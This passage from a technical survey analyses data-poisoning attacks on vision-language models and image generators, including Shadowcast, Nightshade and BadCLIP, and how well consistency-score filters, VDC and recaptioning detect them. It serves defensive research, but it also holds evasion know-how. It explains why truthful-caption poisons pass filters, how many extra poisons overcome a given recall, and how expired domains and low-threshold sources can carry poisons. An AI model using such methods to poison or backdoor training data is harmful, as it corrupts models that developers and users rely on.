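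SafeCLIP then fits two bell curves to the scores and treats a pair as safe if it has a probability above 0.9 of belonging to the curve with the higher average score. Only safe pairs go into normal CLIP training. The model still learns from the other images and captions separately, and the safe set grows by 1% of the data per epoch. In a test on about three million web images, this reduced the success rate of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 0%.

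The slow pass has to be short, since the safe set contained 0.09% of the poisons after one pass but 6.8% after two. Without the pass, the figure was 12.3%, because the scores mean little until the image and text embeddings have some connection. The method also classifies few pairs as safe at first, only about 11% of a dataset of one million.

Feature-collision poisons should contaminate a scorer in the same way. If CLIP trains on a photograph of Biden that it represents as Trump, paired with a caption about Biden, training raises an image–caption similarity score that should be low. Shadowcast's standard setting avoids this problem because the vision encoder is already trained and stays frozen. A developer who trains an encoder on web data and then uses it to filter the same data would face the problem.

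Yang and colleagues also tried SafeCLIP on backdoored images with captions from the correct category. After the warm-up, 94.5% of these images were outside the safe set, but so were about 89% of all pairs in their main experiment on the same dataset, so the score was only slightly better than chance at picking out the poisons. The attack still failed completely. Yang and colleagues credit this partly to SafeCLIP's training method, which uses altered copies of images and matches each image with a similar one to keep the backdoored images from forming a tight cluster.

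### Nightshade: truthful captions for image generators

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) propose Nightshade, a feature-collision attack on text-to-image models, as a way for artists and companies to deter developers from training on their work without permission. In one example, the attacker perturbs an ordinary captioned photograph of a dog until the model's image feature extractor represents it like a picture of a cat. A model trained on enough of these images draws cats when asked for dogs. Shan and colleagues call the cat the destination concept, the reverse of how Xu and colleagues use the term.

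Shan and colleagues tested a filter that scores each image–caption pair with an alignment model similar to CLIP. They set the threshold to remove 10% of clean pairs from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. The filter removed 89% of mismatched pairs, in which the image visibly contradicted the caption, and 47% of the Nightshade poisons.

Discarding the Nightshade poisons that the similarity filter detected reduced the attack's success rate by less than 4 percentage points. Shan and colleagues had made 300 poisons for each concept, and the filter caught 47% of them, leaving 159. In their main experiments, the attack reached 70–80% success with only 50 poisons and more than 84% with 200. The filter would have had to catch more than 83% of the poisons to leave fewer than 50. Its measured precision, 91% for mismatched pairs and 63% for Nightshade, would also be much lower at realistic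 poisoning rates.

Shan and colleagues conclude that the perturbations have little effect on the alignment model, which was trained for a different task from the feature extractor under attack. But the filter caught 47% of the poisons, while random removal at the same threshold would have caught only 10%. Since the captions are truthful, this suggests that the perturbations did lower many of the scores, though not by enough to separate poisons from badly captioned clean pairs. Differences between the poisons' captions and the clean sample's could also have contributed, but Nightshade selects captions that focus closely on the poisoned concept, which should raise the poisons' scores if it has any effect.

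### Shadowcast and MP-Nav

Li and colleagues compared a similarity filter, which they call CLIPScore, with other defences on 19 attacks. Its recall was above 93% on six attacks, including the standard ones with wrong captions, and below 27% on the other thirteen. The average of 36.5% is therefore not typical of either group.

The table also includes VDC, a filter that queries a multimodal model about each image. In targeted poisoning, the attacker pairs one chosen image with captions from the wrong category. A patch backdoor adds a visible patch to many images and pairs them with captions from the attacker's chosen category. MP-Nav is a Shadowcast-style attack with deliberately chosen concepts and images.

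| Attack | Is the caption visibly wrong? | CLIPScore: poison recall | CLIPScore: clean false positives | VDC: poison recall | VDC: clean false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | Yes | 100% | 4.8% | 32% | 31.0% |
| MM-Poison | Yes | 99.7% | 4.7% | 99.2% | 10.1% |
| Patch backdoor | Yes | 97.4% | 4.6% | 98.4% | 31.0% |
| Shadowcast | No | 0% | 5.2% | 14% | 23.4% |
| MP-Nav | No | 0% | 5.1% | 0% | 23.4% |

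On Shadowcast and MP-Nav, CLIPScore discarded about 5% of clean pairs and no poisons. Removing the same share of pairs at random would have done slightly better. However, both tests probably used few poisons. Every recall figure that Li and colleagues report is a whole percentage for Shadowcast and a multiple of five for MP-Nav, as would be expected with 100 and 20 poisons respectively. If those counts are right, the true recall could be as high as about 3% for Shadowcast and 14% for MP-Nav, which would still be too low to stop either attack.

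Training on the filtered data gave the same result for Shadowcast. The attack succeeded 97.17% of the time without a defence, and filtering reduced this by 0.17 points. The published rates for this attack are all consistent with a test of 600 answers, in which 0.17 points would be one answer.

MP-Nav's success rate fell by 12.67 points after filtering, even though the filter removed none of its poisons. The drop was probably caused by the change in the clean data or by ordinary variation between training runs. When Li and colleagues removed randomly chosen clean pairs from the MP-Nav dataset and kept every poison, success fell even further, from 94.33% to 76.00%. A modest drop in attack success after filtering is therefore weak evidence that the filter removed any poisons.

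### Where the poisons' scores lie

Shadowcast's scores shifted mostly in the middle of the distribution, so only 2% of the poisons fell below the threshold that removed 5% of clean pairs.

Li and colleagues also measured the Wasserstein distance, which shows how uneven the shift was. Let $Q_c(u)$ be the score below which a fraction $u$ of the clean pairs lie, and $Q_p(u)$ the same for the poisons. The Wasserstein distance is the average gap between the two:

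$$W_1=\int_0^1 \big|Q_p(u)-Q_c(u)\big|\,du$$

Shadowcast's perturbation did not lower every score by the same amount. If it had, the average gap between poison and clean scores would have equaled the gap at the median, but the average gap was 0.21 interquartile ranges and the gap at the median was 0.55. The average poison score was therefore at most 0.21 interquartile ranges below the average clean score. The lowest-scoring poisons scored higher than the lowest-scoring clean pairs.

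Suppose, for illustration, that clean scores follow a normal distribution with a median of 0.300 and an interquartile range of 0.040. The threshold that removes 5% of clean pairs is then about 0.251, and the median poison scores 0.278. Nearly half of the poisons and about 18% of the clean pairs score between those two values. Raising the threshold to 0.278 would catch half of the poisons but also remove 23% of the clean pairs. At Shadowcast's published success rates, the 50 poisons left from an original 100 would still be enough for the attack to work most of the time.

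MP-Nav's poisons were even harder to distinguish from clean pairs. The median poison scored slightly higher than the median clean pair, and 10% of the poisons were below the 5% threshold, though that is only two images out of about 20.

Scoring the original photographs of Biden with the same captions would show how much of Shadowcast's shift came from the perturbation and how much from differences in the captions. Li and colleagues made weaker versions of the attack, with success rates of 10% and 55%, but they give numerical shifts only for the strongest version, which succeeded 97.2% of the time.

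### Checks that read the image

Some filters use a model's account of what the image shows instead of comparing embeddings. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, start from the idea that the image and label disagree in both poisoned and mislabelled examples. To look for this disagreement, their Versatile Data Cleanser generates questions about the image, has a multimodal language model answer them from the image, and evaluates whether the answers fit the label.

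For a Shadowcast poison, the questions might be about who is in the picture and what he is doing. If the model interprets the image as a person would, it answers that Joe Biden is speaking at a podium. The caption describes the same thing, so the filter should find no inconsistency, just as a human inspector would find none.

The results from Li and colleagues fit this explanation. VDC flagged a smaller share of the Shadowcast poisons (14%) than of the clean pairs (23.4%). The poisons' detailed and accurate captions may have helped them pass. Filtering with VDC reduced Shadowcast's success by 0.17 points, the same reduction as with CLIPScore.

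Truthful captions only partly explain VDC's low recall. It also caught just 32% of the targeted poisons, whose captions were plainly wrong, while flagging 31% of the clean pairs, which is barely better than chance. On MM-Poison, it caught nearly every poison. Li and colleagues used web captions for the targeted poisoning test and captions from COCO, a curated dataset, for MM-Poison. Web captions often describe an image loosely, which may explain the many false alarms but not why VDC missed so many obvious mismatches. Zhu and colleagues describe VDC as a check on images and labels, and it may be less reliable when the text is a free-form caption.

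Recaptioning goes further and discards the original captions. Shan and colleagues used BLIP, an image-captioning model, to recaption every image in a dataset poisoned with Nightshade, then trained image generators on the new pairs. The attack's success rate fell by less than 6 points. BLIP's captions often named the poisoned concept or something related to it, so a perturbed photograph of a dog that already had an accurate caption got another caption about a dog and stayed in the training data.

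Shan and colleagues write that this defence depends on a robust captioning model that extracts the correct text from poisoned images. If "correct" means true to what people see, a more robust captioner would make the defence less effective, because it would describe the dog even more reliably. The defence would work if the perturbation also caused the captioner to output "a cat". The generator would then learn to connect cat-like features with the word "cat", which is a correct association even though the caption would look wrong to a person.

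The same reasoning applies to Shadowcast. A defender could use a clean copy of LLaVA-1.5, the model under attack, to caption each training image. If the collision is close enough, the model should identify Biden as Trump in the perturbed photographs. The defender could then flag pairs whose original captions disagree with the new ones, or train on the new captions. The new captions would lose detail from the clean data and add the model's own mistakes, which might harm the trained model more than the attack would.

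### The encoders behind the results

Li and colleagues do not say which CLIP checkpoint their CLIPScore filter used or which vision encoder their Shadowcast experiment attacked. If the two encoders differed, as seems likely, the 0% recall applies only to filters that score pairs with a different encoder from the one attacked.

The paper's results for BadCLIP, a trigger backdoor, also conflict. In the main comparison, CLIPScore removed 97.7% of the BadCLIP poisons at a 3.6% false-positive rate. In the experiment on score distributions, only 2% of the poisons scored below the threshold at a 5% false-positive rate, and their median score was almost the same as that of clean pairs. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

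A difference in attack strength is unlikely to be the explanation, because the distribution experiment lists a success rate of 69.8% for BadCLIP and the results of the main comparison imply almost exactly the same figure. Retraining also supports the 97.7% recall, since CLIPScore filtering reduced the attack's success by 69.5 points, nearly to zero. Removing only 2% of the poisons would almost certainly not have reduced it that much.

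The experiments may disagree because they used different CLIP checkpoints. BadCLIP's trigger makes an image align with the attacker's chosen text, so an encoder that responds to the trigger could give the pair a normal score while another gives it a low one. One of the experiments may also contain a mistake. The two experiments agree more closely on Shadowcast. Recall was 0% in one and 2% in the other, and the attack still worked after filtering. However, the size and shape of Shadowcast's score shift come from the same experiment as the doubtful BadCLIP figure, so they deserve less confidence than the recall.

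None of these studies clearly reports a consistency score from the exact encoder that a feature-collision poison was made to fool. Shan and colleagues used an alignment model separate from the attacked feature extractor. They suggest that a defender might make the poisons easier to detect by customising an alignment model so that the perturbations fool it too, but they leave this to future work.

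They did run one test that comes closer to scoring with the target model. They used a clean pretrained generator to compute each pair's training loss instead of its similarity, then discarded the pairs with the highest loss. In their default set-up, the attacker makes the poisons with the feature extractor of the model under attack. If the loss came from that same model, it reflected how poorly the dog caption fitted the cat-like features.

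This filter also caught 47% of the poisons at a 10% false-positive rate, and reduced the attack's success by less than 5 points. Shan and colleagues explain that clean web data is so varied and noisy that much of it has a high loss too. A scorer may therefore respond to the collision and still miss about half of the poisons. The result doesn't show how well a consistency score would do, because a generator's loss measures how well it reconstructs an image from noise with the help of the caption, and may depend only weakly on whether the caption names the right animal.

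## Caption noise in clean data and the cost of a threshold

Feature-collision poisons are hard to separate by consistency score partly because many clean pairs also have low scores. Most captions in web datasets began as alt text, the description that website owners attach to an image for screen readers and for browsers that fail to load it. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites in which 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text, and 10.9% of those with alt text had an uninformative word such as "blank". Many website owners write alt text mainly to rank higher in search results.

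### Why clean pairs score low

Some captions contain nothing an encoder could match to the image. *DataComp* (2023), which set up a competition in filtering web image–text data, includes the example of a bicycle captioned "IMG_2187.jpg". A partial caption, such as a family's surname under a wedding photograph, gives the encoder only slightly more to match.

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *T-MARS*, sorted 500 pairs from LAION by hand, according to what in the image matched the caption:

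| What matches the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Visible content, with no text in the image | 46.7% |
| Only text printed in the image, as on many book covers | 20.7% |
| Both visible content and printed text | 19.1% |
| Visible content, with unrelated text also in the image | 9.8% |
| Nothing | 3.7% |

LAION's curators had already discarded pairs with low similarity scores, so even the 3.7% with unrelated captions had passed that filter. Maini and colleagues attribute most of these mismatches to missing image links.

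Printed text has a large effect on the score. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) found that LAION images without text had an average score of 0.322, and images with text 0.336. Painting over the text lowered the second average to 0.297, while painting over randomly chosen areas lowered it only to 0.326. A plain photograph with a good caption can therefore score lower than a poster that repeats its caption in large letters. Some pairs scored higher without the text, so unrelated text can also lower the score of a good pair. An attacker could choose photographs in which Biden's name appears on a banner, which should raise the score under any encoder that can still read the name.

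OpenAI trained CLIP on English captions, so a correct caption in another language often scores low. Hong and colleagues tested a filter that kept 30% of a web dataset. Pairs with English captions made up 35.5% of the data, and the filter kept 48% of them, so it must have kept only about 20% of the rest. Correct captions for rare subjects can score low for a similar reason. An encoder that saw few pictures of an Igorot dance during training had little chance to learn which words go with them.

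Dead links add mismatched pairs after the curators have finished. Web datasets usually consist of captions and image addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, could obtain only 2.3 million of the about three million pairs in CC3M. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) reports that 119 million of 128 million DataComp pairs were still available. Some websites return a placeholder that reads "this image is no longer available", which the dataset still pairs with the original caption. An attacker can also buy an expired domain and put a poison at the old address. A defender should therefore score the files that will go into training rather than rely on scores the curators computed years earlier.

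Clean data can contain something that works like an attack. Huang and colleagues found 798 similar images in CC3M, about 0.03% of the dataset, that all had the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". They recovered a small pattern from each of two models trained on this kind of data, and each pattern acted as a backdoor trigger for the cake. The patterns worked 92% and 99% of the time when pasted onto other photographs. A consistency check would be unlikely to flag the cake images, since the caption appears to describe them. Huang and colleagues found them by ranking images by how unusual their embeddings were.

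### The LAION and DataComp thresholds

The consistency score is best known for uses unrelated to poisoning. *LAION-5B* (2022) describes how LAION's curators scored about 50 billion image–caption pairs from the web with CLIP ViT-B/32, using a multilingual version for captions in languages other than English. They discarded English pairs below 0.28 and all others below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the data and left just under 6 billion pairs. The threshold for the earlier LAION-400M dataset was 0.30.

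DataComp's standard filter instead keeps the top-scoring 30% of pairs. According to Hong and colleagues, the resulting threshold is 0.281 with CLIP ViT-B/32 and 0.243 with ViT-L/14. A defender who copied LAION's 0.28 threshold but scored with ViT-L/14 would discard far more data than intended.

These curators chose thresholds that improved the accuracy of the models they trained, and they could discard most of the data because the web supplied so much of it. The security tests described earlier removed only 5% or 10% of clean pairs. The clean pairs in Nightshade's test also came from LAION, which had already been filtered to remove the worst captions. On an unfiltered crawl, the threshold that removed 10% of those pairs would remove a much larger share.

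Strict filtering can also make the surviving poisons more effective, because the model may train on each remaining pair more times. In *Filter Like You Test*, the standard procedure is to keep the top 20% of pairs and train on each five or six times. In the Shadowcast experiments, the model trained on each poison once.

### Curation in 2025 and 2026

Many curators now replace web captions instead of discarding pairs with bad ones. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) reduced 2.9 billion pairs to 103.8 million for training image generators. They filtered the images by resolution and predicted visual appeal, then removed unsafe images, near-duplicates, watermarked images and images from stock-photo sites. Four vision-language models then wrote new captions, which took about 79% of the project's 175,000 GPU-hours. None of these steps removed pairs for a low image–caption score,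 although LAION, the largest source, had already applied its own threshold.

Aubin and colleagues also compared automatic scores with human votes on the new captions. The standard CLIP score matched the votes poorly on long captions because CLIP's input is limited to 77 tokens, so they reported LongCLIP scores instead.

Other recent projects follow a similar pattern. *Penguin-VL* (2026) removes blurred, tiny and corrupted images, groups the rest by their CLIP embeddings to keep the mix diverse, and then generates new descriptions. *TuringViT* (2026) generates several captions for each image and gives each a quality score. A good caption must fit its own image and fit other images less well. The second requirement would penalise generic captions such as "a politician at a podium", which also make poisons hard to detect.

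Recaptioning changes the noise without removing it. *Symbal* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2026) studies captioning models that make the same mistake whenever a particular visual feature appears. Careless alt text produces scattered errors, but a captioning model can produce thousands of low-scoring pairs that share a subject and a wrong word, which a defender could easily mistake for an attack. Which recaptioning method leaves the least noise is also hard to tell. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) points out that published datasets differ in captioning model, captioning policy and caption length all at once.

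Recaptioning stops the attacker from controlling the captions, but the Nightshade experiments showed that the attack remains almost as effective when the captioner describes the poisoned images accurately.

Similarity thresholds are still in use. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, had AI coding agents select training data. On DataComp's smallest benchmark, the strongest conventional filter was still the top 30% by CLIP score, though an agent beat it. Agents also selected 10,000 examples from LLaVA-665K, the instruction-tuning set for LLaVA-1.5. The best selection method favoured examples on which the model had a high loss and used a second loss-based rule to remove noise. Before fine-tuning, a feature-collision poison should have an unusually high loss on the attacker's chosen name. If the noise rule misses it, this kind of quality score could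 select the poison over ordinary clean pairs.

### Smaller and cleaner datasets

The Shadowcast experiments used 3,500 detailed image descriptions. Such data has fewer file names used as captions and fewer placeholder images than a web crawl, so the clean scores should spread less and a drop should be easier to see. But the descriptions are long, which makes CLIP's scores less reliable, and a trainer with only 3,500 pairs can't discard 90% of them.

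LLaVA-665K is larger and more mixed, with question-and-answer data and examples that have no image. A correct one-word answer such as "blue" would probably score badly as a caption, so a single threshold could remove most of one source and very little of another. The trainer would need to score the question and answer together, or set a separate threshold for each source.

Deleting some of this data may reduce average performance only slightly. In experiments by Kang and colleagues, 10,000 randomly chosen examples, 1.5% of the pool, gave LLaVA-1.5 more than a third of the improvement it got from the full set. But that figure is an average over eight benchmarks, so it could hide a serious loss on an uncommon subject.

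### Precision depends on how much poison there is

The precision of a filter is the share of removed pairs that really are poisoned. Let $\pi$ be the poisoned share of the dataset, $r$ the poison recall and $f$ the clean false-positive rate. The filter removes a fraction $\pi r$ of the dataset as poisons and $(1-\pi)f$ as clean pairs, so

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The same formula gives the poisoned share of a test set when a paper reports the other three numbers. Writing $P$ for precision and rearranging,

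$$\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}=\frac{P}{1-P}\cdot\frac{f}{r}.$$

For their similarity filter on Nightshade, Shan and colleagues report 63% precision, 47% recall and 10% false positives. These imply odds of $1.70\times0.213\approx0.36$, or a test set that was about 27% poison. Their figures for mismatched pairs imply about 53%. These shares are only inferences, and rounding or averaging over concepts could shift them. Still, no real dataset is likely to contain so much poison. If 1% of the pairs were poisoned, the same Nightshade filter would have a precision of

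$$\frac{0.01\times0.47}{0.01\times0.47+0.99\times0.10}\approx4.5\%.$$

The table applies the two measured recalls to other poison shares, with false positives fixed at 10%.

| Poisoned share of the dataset | Precision at 47% recall | Precision at 89% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 61% | 75% |
| 1% | 4.5% | 8.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.47% | 0.88% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.09% |

Better recall cannot fix this, because even a filter that caught every poison at the same false-positive rate would have a precision of only about 9% if poisons made up 1% of the data. A filter with 47% recall would need a false-positive rate below 0.5% for half of the pairs it removed to be poisons at that share.

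### The poisons that remain

A trainer with data to spare may accept low precision, provided the filter leaves too few poisons for the attack to work.

If 50 poisons were added to the 3,500 clean pairs from Shadowcast, a filter that performed as well as the one in the Nightshade test would remove about 23 poisons and 350 clean pairs. In Shadowcast, about 30 poisons were enough for success rates above 60%. Because the filter also shrinks the dataset, the roughly 27 poisons left would make up about 0.85% of it, the same share as 30 poisons in the full set. A filter that catches nearly half of the poisons may therefore leave enough for the attack to succeed more often than not.

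This rough estimate combines two studies. The recall comes from web images poisoned to attack image generators, and the success rate comes from a vision-language model. Results from Li and colleagues suggest that the true recall on Shadowcast could be much lower.

An attacker who expects the filter can add more poisons. A filter with 47% recall leaves about 50 of 95 poisons, enough for a success rate above 95% on the Trump-to-Biden task. Generating the extra 45 takes about an hour of computing. The trainer can offset this only by raising the recall, which usually means discarding many more clean pairs.

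### Which clean pairs a filter discards

The clean pairs that a similarity filter removes are not a random sample. Hong and colleagues audited DataComp's top-30% filter on 12.8 million web pairs, using keywords, automated face analysis and website locations to estimate which people and places the data concerned. Captions that mentioned gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed less often than captions with other identity terms. Pairs from websites in non-Western countries also passed less often. Restricting the comparison to English captions reduced this gap but did not always close it.

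The filter also widened some existing imbalances. Among about 11,000 images with a single detected face, the face-analysis software labelled 42.1% more as male than as female. After filtering, the difference rose to 63.9%. The results for race were less simple. Images the software associated with Asian people had the lowest pass rate, followed by those associated with white, Latino and Black people.

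Hong and colleagues caution that the software makes mistakes and that the audit doesn't establish what causes the low scores. For example, some groups may appear more often on websites with better alt text. But a trainer loses the same images whatever the cause.

Stock-photo sites had the highest pass rate of any website category, and several major American and British news sites also had high pass rates. Shadowcast's standard poisons are photographs of a famous American politician with detailed English captions, so they resemble the data that tends to pass this filter. Raising the threshold could therefore discard many unusual clean pairs before it removed the poisons.

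Unusual examples can be valuable. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) used the same amount of compute to train models on 10 billion and 100 billion lightly filtered image–text pairs from the web. The larger dataset brought no significant improvement on standard Western-centred benchmarks, but it raised one model's accuracy at recognising where household photographs came from, from 35.9% to 41.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the gain to rare cultural subjects that only the larger dataset covered well.

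They also compared three sets of 5 billion English pairs: the pairs with the highest CLIP scores, pairs selected by a purpose-built classifier, and a random sample. CLIP filtering gave the best results on Western-centred tasks, but both filtered sets did worse than the random sample on tests of cultural diversity, a loss that the standard benchmarks alone would not have revealed.

Shan and colleagues likewise warn that removing unusual clean examples would probably damage a model, though they did not measure this. Other evidence suggests that the damage depends on the filtering criterion. Huang and colleagues removed the most unusual 10% of CC3M and found little change in accuracy, which they attribute to the amount of junk in the data. Maini and colleagues removed half of the examples from several LAION samples. When they removed those with the lowest CLIP scores, ImageNet accuracy fell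 slightly, from 26.3% to 25.7% in the largest test with a ResNet-50 image encoder. When they first masked any text in the images and then removed the lowest-scoring examples, accuracy rose to 32.5%.

### Choosing a threshold without knowing the poison rate

A trainer can choose an acceptable false-positive rate without knowing the poison rate. The trainer scores a set of trusted clean pairs and places the threshold so that, say, 1% of them fall below it. These pairs must resemble the data under inspection in language, caption length and source, or the actual rate will differ. The set must also be large, since a 1% threshold based on 1,000 pairs depends on the ten lowest scores.

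LAION uses separate thresholds for English and other languages. A trainer can extend this by setting a threshold for each language or source, so that the filter removes the same share of clean pairs from each and doesn't remove almost all of one group. But an attacker can then submit poisons through whichever source has the lowest threshold.

The number of flagged pairs is weak evidence of whether an attack has taken place. Suppose the trainer accepts a 10% false positive rate and checks the 3,550 pairs in the earlier example. If all of them were clean, the filter would flag 355 on average, with a standard deviation of about 18. With 50 poisons among them and 47% recall, it would flag about 373. Chance or slightly worse captions could easily produce that difference.

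A trainer could instead remove a fixed percentage of the data. Huang and colleagues did this using a score for how isolated each image's embedding is. Removing 1% of CC3M was enough to stop a backdoor with a patch trigger, and removing 5% stopped other kinds. These small cuts worked because the score ranked nearly all the poisons above nearly all the clean pairs. The consistency score doesn't rank truthful poisons this well, so a trainer would have to remove much more data and still wouldn't know how much was enough.

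### Deletion or human review

Human reviewers who check flagged pairs to rescue clean data would probably put the poisons back, because the captions match what the images show. In the example, reviewers would see about 16 pairs for every poison. Each poison is a photograph of Joe Biden with a caption about Joe Biden, so they conclude that the filter made a mistake and restore the pair. They delete clean pairs that have file names for captions. If they do this consistently, the dataset ends up with better captions but still contains all 50 poisons.

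Reviewers can still recognise visible faults, such as placeholder images, foreign-language captions and printed text that might have distorted the encoder's output, and decide whether to keep those pairs. They should treat a low-scoring pair with no visible fault as more suspicious, and it needs a further test, such as scoring with a second encoder, before it goes back into the training data.

Reviewing flagged pairs in groups also helps. In a small, general set of image descriptions, 23 flagged captions about the same politician would stand out, even though each looks correct by itself. This is harder with web data, where the number of captions about a subject varies widely without any attack. When Shan and colleagues repeatedly drew two random samples of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B, the frequencies of more than 19% of concepts differed by over 30% between the samples.

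For a large web dataset, deleting flagged pairs is usually safer because the trainer can replace them, provided the replacements include the languages and subjects that the filter tends to remove. In a small fine-tuning set, the trainer can sometimes keep the caption and replace the image with a fresh copy from the original publisher. This removes the perturbation if the attacker altered the image after publication, but not if the attacker published it.

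## Whether a poison made for one encoder fools another

An independent encoder gives a feature-collision poison an unusually low consistency score only if the perturbation changes how that encoder represents the image. The attacker optimised the perturbation against one network, the source encoder, and it may work fully, partly or hardly at all on others. How well the perturbation transfers affects both the defender's chance of catching the poison and how many models it can harm.

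### Three meanings of transfer

Transfer is a matter of degree. Let $H$ be a second encoder, $x_d$ the clean photograph of Biden, $x_p$ the poison made from it and $x_o$ the photograph of Trump that the poison imitates. One way to measure transfer is the share of the distance from Biden to Trump that the poison's embedding covers under $H$:

$$\tau_H=\frac{\big(H(x_p)-H(x_d)\big)\cdot\big(H(x_o)-H(x_d)\big)}{\|H(x_o)-H(x_d)\|_2^2}$$

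If $\tau_H=0$, the perturbation has not moved the embedding towards Trump, and if $\tau_H=1$, it has moved the embedding the whole way. The embedding can also drift sideways, towards neither man, which $\tau_H$ does not measure.

Published studies usually don't measure whether a poison made for one encoder fools another, and they use "transfer" for three different results. The first is movement, where the second encoder's embedding changes in any direction by enough to spoil its output. The second is imitation, where the embedding moves to the concept the attacker chose. The third is harm, where a model built on the second encoder misbehaves after training on the poisons.

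A poison can do harm without making an image's features imitate those of another concept. In *DP²-VL*, Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) perturb private photographs to stop anyone from fine-tuning a vision-language model to recognise the people in them. The perturbations push each image's features towards the opposite of their original direction, which need not correspond to any concept. They still disrupt fine-tuning, and Miao and colleagues report that the protection works on several models. Jian and Yang also report that their preference-training poisons transfer between models, although those perturbations don't aim for a collision even on the source model.

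If the encoder is frozen, a poison can do harm only by changing the features the language model uses, because a perturbation that left them unchanged would teach the model nothing false. A transferred poison that works may still change those features only slightly, and it may leave the pooled vector, which the consistency score uses, almost unchanged.

### Shadowcast poisons made on other models

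Xu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could poison LLaVA-1.5 without access to its encoder. They made poisons using two other open vision-language models, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, and fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on them. The attack became less effective but generally still worked. In seven of the eight combinations of task and source model, the success rate rose consistently as they added poisons. The exception was JunkFood-to-HealthyFood with poisons from MiniGPT-v2. Poisons made using LLaVA-1.5 also lost some of their effect on MiniGPT-v2 but generally still worked.

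The two source models, MiniGPT-v2 and InstructBLIP, probably use the same encoder. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports that LLaVA-1.5 uses OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, while MiniGPT-v2 uses ViT-G/14 from EVA-CLIP, a separately trained family of CLIP-style encoders. It lists the same EVA-CLIP encoder for BLIP2, and *Revisiting CroPA* (2025), a replication study of attacks on vision-language models, reports that InstructBLIP shares BLIP2's encoder. The Shadowcast tests therefore seem to cover only one pair of encoders, though in both directions.

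A difference between encoders is unlikely to explain the JunkFood-to-HealthyFood exception, because the InstructBLIP poisons for that task worked. Image size may have contributed, since MiniGPT-v2 takes 448-by-448-pixel images, larger than LLaVA-1.5's input, and shrinking a poison can weaken its perturbation. Xu and colleagues also prepared the two sets of poisons differently, to match how each source model trains.

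*Revisiting CroPA* found much weaker transfer between what appear to be the same two encoders. It tested perturbations that control a trained model's answers. Those made on BLIP2 worked passably on InstructBLIP but failed on OpenFlamingo, which has the same encoder as LLaVA-1.5. Poisons may transfer better because they act together, whereas a perturbation used on a trained model must control each answer by itself. Dozens of poisons that each move the features only part of the way towards Trump could still teach the model the wrong name.

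Xu and colleagues measured only the trained model's answers, so their experiment shows that the transferred poisons cause harm. It remains unknown how far the poisons' embeddings moved under LLaVA-1.5's encoder, which would determine their consistency scores.

### Nightshade across image generators

Shan and colleagues tested transfer among four image generators. They trained one, LD-CC, from scratch on a million captioned images, and updated the other three, Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd, with 100,000 new pairs each. In every test, the attacker used one model to make 200 poisons, and the trainer trained the same model or another on data that included them.

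| Model used to make the poisons | Trained model: LD-CC | Trained model: Stable Diffusion 2 | Trained model: Stable Diffusion XL | Trained model: DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LD-CC | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

When the attacker and the trainer used the same model, the attack succeeded 91% of the time on average. Between different models, success rates ranged from 72% to 90% and averaged about 83%. Poisons made on Stable Diffusion XL transferred best. Shan and colleagues suggest this is because the stronger model extracts more general features.

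These rates show that the poisons damaged the models, but not whether the models learned to draw the concept the attacker chose. An attack counted as successful if a CLIP classifier assigned the generated picture to any concept other than the one in the prompt. If the attacker wanted requests for a dog to produce a cat, a deformed animal that the classifier labelled as a horse would count just as much as a cat. The evidence of damage is that clean models fail the same test less than 8% of the time.

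The large number of poisons also hides some of the loss in transfer. When the attacker made the poisons with the trained model itself, 50 were enough for 70–80% success. In the weakest pairings, 200 transferred poisons did about as much damage as those 50.

### Why Nightshade had little effect on CLIP-style scores

Shan and colleagues attribute the 47% recall of their CLIP-style filter to a difference in training between the alignment model and the generator's feature extractor. The alignment model learns to match images with text and tends to focus on high-level content, while the feature extractor learns to reconstruct images and may rely more on fine detail. A perturbation that changes the extractor's features could therefore leave the alignment model's features mostly intact.

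This explanation is plausible, but it relies on comparing two results that measure different things. The success rates in the table show the combined effect of 200 poisons on a trained model, while the filter's recall depends on how many individual pairs fall below a threshold. If the perturbations moved every encoder's embeddings part of the way, the attack could succeed often in training and still get past the filter. To test the explanation, researchers would have to measure how far the embeddings move under both kinds of encoder.

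Encoders can also differ in ways unrelated to their training task. *Grounding-Driven Attack* compared attention maps, which show the parts of an image that most influence an encoder. For the same image, one encoder spread its attention over several regions, while another concentrated on a few patches. A perturbation that relies on the regions important to one encoder may have little effect on the other.

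Differences in training task probably explain only part of the low transfer. Shadowcast attacks a CLIP image encoder, which learned the same task as the CLIP models that defenders use for filtering. If different training tasks were the main obstacle to transfer, a CLIP filter should catch Shadowcast poisons more easily than Nightshade poisons. But in tests by Li and colleagues, CLIP scores flagged at most 2% of the Shadowcast poisons. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different data and different limits on the perturbations, and Shan and colleagues allowed twice as many false positives in their Nightshade tests.

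### Measurements on other encoders

Most recent measurements of transfer come from attacks on models that were already trained, and no model was trained on the poisons. These measurements are therefore evidence of movement or imitation, but not of harm in the sense used here.

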